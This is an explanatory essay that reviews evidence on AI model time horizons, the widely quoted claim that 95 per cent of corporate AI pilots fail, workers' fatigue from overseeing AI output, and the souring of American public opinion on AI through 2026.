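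In November 2025, METR tested a successor to GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which it called "on-trend". But the likely range ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the result was compatible with a plateau or even a decline since August. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's write-up.

### Where the 95 per cent came from

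The figure in Estrada's headline comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a 26-page report with MIT's name on it. The team belongs to Project NANDA, which is trying to build infrastructure that lets AI agents find and work with one another. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

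*The GenAI Divide* examined how far organisations had got with general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and with tools that a vendor or the company itself had built for a particular task. The last row of the table below follows from the two rows above it.

| Share of organisations | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
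| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |
| Successes as a share of those that ran a pilot | 80% | 25% |

The 95 per cent figure covers every organisation outside the 5 per cent that succeeded with a task-specific tool. It therefore includes the 40 per cent that had never looked at such a tool and another 40 per cent that had looked at one but not tried it. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, three-quarters failed. That rate is still high, but it applies only to task-specific tools. For general chatbots, which most people have in mind when they talk about AI, the failure rate was about one in five.

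"The GenAI Divide" also reports that companies deployed about 67 per cent of the tools they bought from outside partners and about 33 per cent of those they built themselves. If those figures are right, 95 per cent of pilots can have failed only if most of the deployed tools turned out to be useless.

Their definition of success also changes. In a note under the chart, a tool succeeds if users or executives say that it brought a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and they say they measured returns six months after the pilot. In the summary, they leave out productivity and write that 95 per cent of organisations "are getting zero return". But a company that has not measured a return may still have one. They quote a vice-president of procurement at a drug company who asks how to put a number on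 a tool that helps a team work faster.

The sample was also small. The report doesn't give the number of organisations behind each percentage, but if it was the 52 interviewed, the 5 per cent that succeeded were two or three companies. The report also has no comparison group. Companies abandon plenty of ordinary software projects, and Senator notes that AI projects in the 1980s often failed for the same non-technical reasons as other software. Without a failure rate for ordinary software projects, nobody can tell how much of the NANDA figure is due to AI.

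Challapally and colleagues disclosed many of these limits. They called the chart's numbers "directionally accurate", warned that the companies willing to talk might be unusual, and accepted that six months may be too short to judge a complex system. Their explanation of the failures is more convincing than their headline. The custom tools broke on unusual cases, did not fit the way people worked, and repeated mistakes that users had already corrected. One corporate lawyer kept going back to ChatGPT because she could steer it, even though her firm had paid $50,000 for a contract analysis tool. She still would not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts because it did not retain her clients' preferences between sessions.

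The report also found that people at more than 90 per cent of the companies regularly used personal AI accounts for work, though only 40 per cent of the companies had bought a subscription. If those employees saved time, the gain would rarely appear in a company's financial results, because the finance department did not know about it. Some companies reported large savings, such as $2 million to $10 million a year from ending outsourcing contracts.

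Critics of AI quoted *The GenAI Divide*, but the report was partly a sales pitch for the next kind of AI product. It argued that companies should buy agents that remember and learn, and warned that the time to choose was running out. It also named NANDA, the project that produced it, among the frameworks that would decide which vendors succeed.

### How the figure spread

Within a week, articles had applied the 95 per cent figure to organisations, pilots and investments, which are different things. On 19 August, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) reported that 95 per cent of organisations saw no return. On 25 August, RCPmag's headline, *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025), applied the figure to investments. An article titled *MIT report* on a small British website said the report drew on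 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, more than double the real numbers.

Journalists were only partly to blame for this. The report's summary moves from organisations to pilots within three sentences, so Estrada's headline was a fair reading of the first page. Fortune (2025) also published an article the next day about employees' private use of chatbots, but those findings never became as famous.

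Senator's paper, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, states that "95% of generative pilots at companies are failing" and credits NANDA, without explaining how NANDA arrived at the figure. His first lesson from the 1980s is that AI researchers should be careful about their claims. He meant overly optimistic claims, but people seem to check pessimistic ones less.

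Better evidence on returns arrived in June 2026, from a survey of 951 companies around the world by the consultancy Bain (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*). Among those that had measured their cost savings from AI, nearly 40 per cent had saved less than 10 per cent, although they had aimed for 11 to 20 per cent. The rest had saved 10 per cent or more. Bain sells advice on AI, and companies that measure their savings are probably better run than those that don't, so the true picture may be worse. Still, a company that aims for 15 per cent and saves 7 has had some return, even if a disappointing one.

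### The same verdict three summers running

The doubts of 2025 had already appeared a year earlier. In August 2024, *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024) collected the gloomy opinions of that summer. The bank Goldman Sachs had called generative AI "overhyped" and "wildly expensive", and the investment firm Sequoia thought the AI bubble was reaching a tipping point. American shares had just had their worst sell-off in two years. Large companies were struggling to move projects beyond the trial stage because they worried about accuracy, liability and security. Gartner had placed generative AI past its peak and on the way to the trough.

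A year later the complaints were much the same, with GPT-5 and the NANDA figure as new evidence. In *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025), Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester blamed the disappointment on bosses who ordered every employee to use AI twice a day without any business goal in mind. He said his clients were adjusting their plans rather than pulling out. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG thought it was "early spring", and that stalled pilots were the testing any sensible company does before spending serious money. Senator, also writing after GPT-5's release, judged that generative AI was only then approaching the peak of Gartner's hype cycle, though Gartner believed it had passed the peak the year before.

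In August 2026 Amy Webb, who runs a forecasting consultancy and speaks to more than 100 chief executives a year, told Lichtenberg that she expected something like a bust in corporate AI spending. One of her clients had run 14 or 15 pilots since January and expanded none of them. The executives she spoke to described themselves as stuck in "pilot purgatory", a phrase Goldman had used in 2025.

Each of these verdicts was based on the true observation that most pilots fail. But this will probably be true every summer, because companies keep starting pilots with newer tools and dropping most of them, so we can infer little from it about whether the boom is ending. Spending on AI kept growing after the 2024 verdict, and in 2025 Gartner expected it to rise from nearly $1.5 trillion that year to more than $2 trillion in 2026. Ninety per cent of the companies in Bain's survey planned to increase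 their AI budgets.

### What models could do by late 2026

Results from the following winter contradicted the belief that models had stopped improving. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the best model two months earlier. Even after a recent expansion, METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026), and by May it was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

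On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the pace before GPT-5 had continued, the horizon would have been around 21 hours by then, just over half a working week.

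These time horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimate of 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Part of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was therefore easy, while all the progress since GPT-5 has been on longer tasks, where difficulty does rise with length.

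Marcus's claim that pure scaling will not produce AGI could still be right. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and not just from making models larger. But many readers wrongly took his claim to mean that LLMs had reached their limit.

Progress may even have sped up during the months when people were discussing a plateau. METR sent researchers into Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main finding, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on AI research probably accounts for most of the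 speed-up. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Altman's claim of an "expert in anything" is still an exaggeration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in the November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and a good choice of research question is much harder to reward.

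The same weakness appears in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR has always warned that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, and that it compares AI with a capable newcomer who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of the project.

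This gap helps explain why returns have lagged so far behind test scores. A company's work is full of unwritten rules, unusual customers and results that take months to judge, so a model that can write a week's worth of code may still need someone to tell it what the company wants. Customers have kept paying despite the weak returns. OpenAI's *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025) reported 5 million paid users of its business products at the launch, and the companies in Bain's survey were raising their budgets ten months later, even though many had missed their targets. Hall would see this as patient experimentation and Webb as a habit that is getting expensive. Bain's figures fit both views, because they cover past savings and planned spending, while Hall and Webb disagree about whether the next round of pilots will pay off.

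## Exhaustion among people who work with AI tools

Companies that measure the return on AI mostly count money and hours. They seldom ask how tired their employees are, although the promise of less work is one of the main attractions of the tools. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began asking workers about this, and many said that AI let them do more but left them worn out.

### A company that left AI use to its staff

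From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company gave its staff broad access to generative AI but did not require them to use it. Ye was regularly on site, sat in on meetings, watched how people arranged their days and did more than 40 interviews. She told Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that she and Ranganathan had started without a theory about whether AI reduces work.

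Researchers found that employees who used AI tools worked more. They took on tasks that would once have gone to a colleague or that nobody would have attempted. They typed prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the small breaks in their day disappeared. They also did several jobs at once, such as writing code by hand while an AI produced another version, or leaving agents running during a meeting. They sounded excited about particular tasks, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes one worker who had expected to save time but found that "you don't work less".

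A faster tool can lead to a harder workday, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to write a report, so she finishes two in an eight-hour day. With AI, she gets a draft in minutes and needs two hours to check and correct it. She could finish two reports in half a day, but she does four instead. Her day is as long as before, and she now spends all of it checking and correcting drafts. Her manager comes to expect four reports, so she can't go back to two. If he has also read that AI makes analysts three times as fast, he will ask for six, which takes her twelve hours.

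Ye saw the first part of this at the company. Extra output became the norm, which pushed people to take on still more. Nobody had to tell them to, because they could see how much their colleagues were doing.

Ye and Ranganathan studied one company in an industry receptive to new tools and had no similar company without AI for comparison. They observed heavier workloads and warned that burnout could follow. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, presented that warning as a finding, writing that the added workload had "led to more burnout".

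### The "brain fry" survey

In January 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies about exhaustion, according to Search Engine Journal. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues in Harvard Business Review, reports the results. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the workers who used AI, 14 per cent said they had experienced it. These workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slow decisions. One finance director had gone back and forth with an AI for so long that the resulting work no longer made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

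HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* gives the rates by job:

| Job | Reported brain fry |
|---|---|
| Marketing | 25.9% |
| Human resources | 19.3% |
| Operations | 17.9% |
| Engineering and software development | 17.8% |
| Finance and accounting | 16.7% |
| Information technology | 16.0% |
| Sales and business development | 12.5% |
| Customer service | 10.6% |
| Consultants and service providers | 10.3% |
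| Product management | 8.6% |
| Management and leadership | 8.6% |
| Legal and compliance | 5.6% |

According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, workers with two AI tools rated their productivity much higher than workers with one did. Ratings were higher still among those with three tools, but by a smaller margin, and fell among those with four or more. Checking and correcting the tools' output was the most tiring kind of use. People who did a lot of it reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload than people who did little. Workers with "brain fry" reported making serious mistakes 39 per cent more often, and 34 per cent of them intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25 per cent of other AI users.

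A survey like this can show that many workers recognise an experience and which workers report it most, but it is much less useful for estimating how common the experience is at any one time. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* explains that the 14 per cent had answered yes when asked whether they had *ever* felt this way, so a person with one bad afternoon counts the same as a person who is exhausted every week. The definition also includes the cause, so respondents had to judge for themselves that AI had tired them, rather than a deadline or poor sleep.

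The differences between jobs are less certain than the decimal places imply. The 1,488 people were spread over 12 kinds of job, an average of at most 124 in each. If 100 marketing staff answered, the margin of error on their 26 per cent would be about nine points either way, so their true rate could be the same as that of software developers.

The result about four tools has a different weakness. It compares different people at one time, so workers with four tools may already have had busier jobs, or may have added tools because they were falling behind. BCG also did not measure output. The firm advises companies on AI, and its suggested remedy, redesigning jobs around the technology, is work that consultants sell. That is no reason to think the respondents' answers were false, but a consultancy gains more from naming a syndrome than from reporting that checking is tiring.

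Journalists added some exaggeration. The headline above Rogelberg's article said brain fry was making workers "more exhausted, not more productive", but workers who used two or three tools felt more productive, and 86 per cent of AI users did not report brain fry.

### Work passed on to colleagues

Gabriella Kellerman, one of BCG's authors, had already worked on an earlier report that introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated material that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful, so the recipient has to do the thinking. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports on a September 2025 survey of 1,150 American desk workers, which the coaching company ran with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Forty per cent had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took about two hours to sort out. According to The Decoder, respondents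 classed 15.4 per cent of the work content they received as workslop.

BetterUp estimated that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40 per cent of employees who receive workslop (4,000 × $186 × 12 = $8.9 million). The average across the whole workforce is then about $74 a month.

A later paper, *Workslop*, describes a representative survey of 962 American desk workers. Thirty-eight per cent had received workslop, and dealing with it took them about 3.4 hours a month, or roughly 2 per cent of a full-time job. That is irritating but hardly exhausting. The damage to relationships may matter more, since recipients came to trust the senders less. Of all respondents, 52.7 per cent admitted sending some workslop themselves.

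In another survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (19 per cent) described AI as moving work from the sender to the recipient. One asked colleagues who were about to reply with a chatbot's answer to "assume I've already asked the AI". A company's estimate of its gains from AI may include the time the sender saves but probably leaves out the time the recipient loses.

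### Responsibility for code written by AI

Technostress is the strain of using and adapting to new technology. Software professionals have reason to feel it because their tools change every few months. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) asked 121 of them in 26 countries to describe any experience in which AI had made their work harder. Some gave more than one kind of answer. Sixty-three wrote about software that had become harder to understand, control or maintain, and 59 about extra work and heavier demands. Twenty-nine mentioned the strain of constant learning or the limits of the tools, and ten described changed expectations and relationships at work. Thirteen reported no bad experiences.

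One respondent thought that reviewing AI code, which looked correct but contained subtle errors, had taken longer than writing the feature from scratch. Such impressions can be wrong in either direction. Developers in a METR experiment, for example, believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The question also invited complaints, and de Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative, so their counts are useful mainly for showing what people complain about. Their themes covered four of the five usual kinds of technostress but not work spilling into private time, so the blurred hours at the Berkeley company may be less widespread than the burden of checking AI output.

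*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) explains why checking is such a burden. It draws on interviews with 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI. Developers were still responsible for code that an AI had written, so they had to understand it, and some read it line by line. One said that without this responsibility the work "would be a lot faster". Another said, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong." Several also missed writing code themselves and did not want to spend their days reviewing it.

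Few of the people Alami and colleagues interviewed opposed AI, but strain appeared among both occasional users and those who handed whole tasks to agents. A company therefore can't assume that employees who are enthusiastic about AI are coping.

### Five dimensions of student fatigue

Students have no employer to raise their targets, but they also describe AI as tiring. Miranda, Parreño and Rivera (2026), in *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts*, analysed answers from 1,054 students at three universities in the Philippines, with an average age of 19. They sorted the answers into five dimensions:

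| Dimension | What students described | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive overload | Too much output to absorb, and constant checking | 310 |
| Motivational disengagement | Less initiative and less confidence in their own ability | 270 |
| Moral unease | Guilt about authorship, and work that looked better than their understanding | 190 |
| Attentional drift | Impatience with slower reading, and restless switching between tabs | 125 |
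| Physical strain | Sore eyes, headaches and tiredness after long sessions | 120 |

Miranda and colleagues describe students' AI fatigue as a cycle. AI first makes simple tasks easier, so students use it for harder ones and have to deal with long, dense answers. Strain builds up, and study habits weaken. The fatigue becomes persistent, but by then students find it hard to work without AI, so they go back to it.

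The model is plausible, but the evidence for the order of the stages is weak. The researchers inferred it from what students wrote or said on one occasion and did not follow them over a term. They also asked students in what ways frequent use had "negatively affected" their learning. This assumes that it had, so the counts can't show how common the fatigue is. The dimensions also overlap. A complaint by 44 students that they were stressed because they were not learning in the same way appears under both lost confidence and moral unease.

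Guilt and loss of initiative are not really exhaustion either. Many of the students were unhappy because they were doing less, unlike the Berkeley employees, who were tired from doing more. If "AI fatigue" includes both, it covers problems that need nearly opposite remedies.

### Usage as a target

Some employers now treat heavy AI use as a sign of good work. In 2025 Meta's head of personnel told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year, according to Fortune (2026). A Meta employee also built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by how many tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, they used. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that the total passed 60 trillion in 30 days, or about 700 million per person.

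Amazon had a leaderboard too, and employees there reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb it. Amazon told them that their ranking would not affect performance reviews, but some suspected that managers were watching anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. The practice is called "tokenmaxxing", and Gergely describes it at Microsoft and Salesforce as well in *The Pulse*.

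It soon became expensive. Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, a second Fortune article (2026) reports. Both leaderboards disappeared, and by October Amazon was urging its engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026).

The best evidence on usage targets comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study with access to every query that employees of a Chinese medical device maker sent to an internal AI assistant. In the first month, only 14.8 per cent of employees tried it. The company then required about 5,000 people to send at least 200 queries a month, and fined those who repeatedly fell short about 2 per cent of a month's pay. This led many people to use the assistant for the first time. But 12 per cent of users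 sent exactly 200 queries, 95 per cent sent no more than 220, and 31 per cent of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

Staff complained that meeting the target took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters halved it. Some branches told their staff at once and others waited months, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets. The lower target reduced queries by 29 per person a month, and about 90 per cent of the drop was in repeated or irrelevant queries. The number of useful queries hardly changed, and sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent.

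That gain is surprisingly large, because if a pointless query takes two minutes, 29 of them take about an hour, less than 1 per cent of a working month. Timing could explain part of it, since employees rushed to fill their quota at the end of the month, when many salespeople are also trying to close deals. Branches that passed on the news quickly may also have had better managers, although sales had followed similar trends in the two groups beforehand. Gong and colleagues did not measure tiredness, but they showed that a target can create work whose only purpose is to meet it. Such work also inflates the usage figures that companies cite as evidence that employees want AI.

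### Evidence that AI lightens work

Other workers say that AI has made their jobs easier. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which many reported gains in efficiency or innovation, though more than a quarter said that AI had increased their workload, pressure and time spent on mundane tasks. In the technostress study, one developer wrote that AI had made work "much easier", and 29 of the 121 participants saw it as an opportunity for their careers.

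BCG's survey also found that workers who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks reported less burnout, though not necessarily less mental fatigue. Burnout is lasting physical and emotional distress from chronic stress at work, while brain fry is a short-term overload of attention. An accountant who no longer copies figures between spreadsheets may therefore dread her job less but still have a headache at the end of the day.

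AI can also relieve worry before a difficult task. A Danish developer had to connect an app to two phone systems and had no idea how. He said the stress had gone because Claude would analyse the problem first, but he worried instead about whether its answer would work. With the assistant, a salesperson at the medical-device company could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

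Most of this evidence is also self-reported, and it more often describes relief from particular tasks than shorter days. It is compatible with the Berkeley study, in which people enjoyed the tools and filled the time they saved with more work.

### Tired by the tools or by the expectations

The analyst with four reports a day is tired because of the tool and how she uses it, while the analyst with six is also tired because her manager overestimates the tool. Real workplaces mix these causes, but in some cases the cause is fairly clear.

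Willison (2026), an independent programmer with no manager, works on two or three projects in parallel with AI and has little mental energy left for the day after an hour or two. He knows people who lose sleep because they can't resist "just one more prompt". He is one person, but the Berkeley staff weren't under orders either. In separate studies, the BCG respondents and the software professionals both named checking AI output as a main source of strain, so it is fairly well established that supervising AI is tiring. Whether it is more tiring than the work it replaces is much less certain, because none of these researchers measured the same people's fatigue with and without AI.

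In every study that examined the role of employers, pressure to use AI was associated with greater strain. In the BCG survey, workers reported more fatigue if their team pressed them to use AI or if they expected their employer to demand more output because of it. Those whose employers valued work-life balance reported less strain, even when they used AI heavily. The Danish company rated its employees on a five-level scale of AI "maturity", and one developer assumed that colleagues were "motivated to use AI by fear". Alami and colleagues conclude that AI itself gives rise to the strain and that the company's campaign amplifies it, though they do not present this as proof of cause. Exhausted people may also judge their employers more harshly, which would produce the same pattern.

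The claim that managers expect *too much* has the least support. Several software professionals said their bosses now wanted everything faster, with one writing, "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster". But nobody compared those deadlines with the time AI had saved. Some of the deadlines may have been reasonable, and the developers may simply have disliked losing the slack they had gained.

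An experiment could separate the effects of AI tools from those of shorter deadlines. A company could give one group of teams AI and keep their deadlines the same, give a second group AI and shorter deadlines, and change nothing for a third, then measure tiredness and output for several months. If the first group ended up no more tired than the third, the deadlines would be the main cause of the exhaustion.

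## The turn in American public opinion, 2021 to 2026

In February 2026, only 38 per cent of employed Americans used a chatbot for any task at work. Unease about AI extends well beyond that group, and pollsters were already measuring it before ChatGPT existed.

### The Pew question, year by year

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

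| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Over the same period the share who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18 to 9 per cent.

Nearly all of the national rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was becoming famous. Since then the total has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points in the latest survey (Pew Research Center, 2026). But some age groups have moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, and a majority of them are now, for the first time, more concerned than excited. Among people aged 50 to 64,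 concern fell in three surveys in a row, from 59 to 47 per cent. The sample for a single age group is small enough that a change of a few points could be chance, but a steady fall of 12 points probably isn't.

Pew changed its wording after the first survey, in 2021, which asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these might recognise speech or pictures (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The 2022 result was almost the same as in 2021, so the new wording is unlikely to explain the jump in 2023.

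The question also doesn't measure how strong a concern is. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now badly frightened gives the same answer both times. Answers to other questions did change. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Pew survey from October 2026, presented by Park (2026) in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, found more people worried that AI was moving too fast. The shares who expected AI to harm the environment and schools also rose sharply, and young adults drove both increases.

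### People who use AI and dislike it

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in the summer of 2024. In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, but in 2026 it asked whether people ever use them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have said yes to the old question but might say no to the new one, so the real growth may be larger than 16 points. About a quarter of adults now use a chatbot every day.

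Thirty per cent of all adults, or about three-fifths of chatbot users, said that chatbots improve their productivity, and only 5 per cent of adults said that chatbots hurt it. Yet 40 per cent of adults expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected it to be good. For their own lives, the figures were 31 and 23 per cent.

Some people must be both users and critics of AI. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots, and their concern has risen faster than that of any other age group. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 50 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Knowing about AI isn't the same as using it, and people may overrate their knowledge, but the figures don't support the hope that familiarity reduces concern.

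Some people also use AI reluctantly. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports that a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina told researchers she had to learn AI to stay competitive in the job market, even if it conflicted with her ethics.

### Weariness, fear, distrust and overinvestment

The best-known poll on weariness, by Talker Research (2026), found that 54 per cent of 2,000 Americans were getting tired of hearing about AI. Talker, a commercial firm, paid for and ran the poll itself. It surveyed people with internet access online over four days in March, which suggests that respondents came from a panel they had chosen to join. Pew and Quinnipiac instead select people at random, so that everyone has some chance of being asked.

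Roser's comparison leaves out polls of panels that anyone can join, which sometimes produce absurd results. He cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel and got 3 per cent.

Talker's figure of 54 per cent is a rough one. The poll found that 69 per cent of Americans use AI, close to the 73 per cent that Quinnipiac's figures imply have tried it. But it also found more people positive about AI than negative, by 40 per cent to 30, while all five of the random-sample surveys that Roser compared found the opposite. Talker may have reached people who like AI more than most, and they would presumably tire of the subject more slowly. On the other hand, people who answer online polls probably see more about AI than others do. Talker has also published only one poll, which can't show that weariness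 is growing. People are certainly hearing more about AI, however. About half of adults had heard a lot about it by 2026, up from 26 per cent in 2022, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in the full version of *Americans and AI 2026*.

Fear is much better documented. Pew found that 71 per cent of adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 per cent. In September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents to a later edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

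In Quinnipiac's March survey, only 21 per cent of Americans thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, and 27 per cent hardly ever trusted it. Those figures had barely changed in a year, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good had risen by 11 points. The growing pessimism therefore did not come from people finding AI's answers less reliable.

In the same survey, 51 per cent of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 per cent about as fast, and 8 per cent more slowly.

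In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 54 per cent of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22 per cent thought the amount was right and 4 per cent thought it was too little. YouGov recruits its panel through open sign-up, so its results call for some caution, but its result on jobs was within eight points of Pew's and Quinnipiac's. More importantly, YouGov did not ask people for their reasons. Those who said companies were investing too much might think that AI is a bubble, that it works but the money should go elsewhere, or that it works so well that companies should stop.

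### Do Americans think AI doesn't work?

Hardly anyone in these polls thinks AI is a trick. In Talker's survey, 30 per cent said AI had completely lived up to what they had been told it could do, 48 per cent said it partially had, 17 per cent thought it might soon, and 6 per cent said it never would. In Quinnipiac's survey, only the 8 per cent who found progress slower than expected could count as disappointed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans were also optimistic about AI's contribution to science, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes hopes for AI alongside growing worry.

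People can distrust AI's answers and still think the programs are very capable. When Quinnipiac asked people to imagine a program proven to read medical scans better than a human, 81 per cent still wanted both the program and a human, and only 3 per cent would rely on the program alone. Wanting both is sensible even for someone who accepts that the program is better, because the two make different mistakes.

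The polls may miss some disbelief among people who don't use chatbots. Six in ten of them gave lack of interest as a major reason, but someone who thinks chatbots are useless would probably give that reason too. None of these pollsters asked people what they think AI can do, such as write a working program or prove a theorem. Americans may therefore still underestimate AI without being aware of it, as the 51 per cent who were surprised by its speed evidently had.

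Americans have soured on AI even though they mostly think it has met or exceeded expectations, which is nearly the reverse of the hype cycle.

### From opinion to opposition

In May 2026 a graduation crowd booed Gloria Caulfield, a Florida property executive, when she called AI "the next Industrial Revolution". Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports this alongside a Gallup survey in which only 18 per cent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. A video of one crowd is weak evidence of national opinion, but graduates about to look for their first jobs have more reason than most to dislike the comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

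Opposition has had more effect on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Opponents blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. Some of those projects may still be built, but developers also cancelled a record number in the first quarter of 2026. In Missouri, voters removed half of a city council over a $6 billion data centre, which was then blocked.

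Seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their own community, according to a May Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Quinnipiac found 65 per cent against and 24 per cent in favour in March. Of those against, 72 per cent cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. But the pollsters offered only these three reasons, so respondents could not say that they objected to AI itself.

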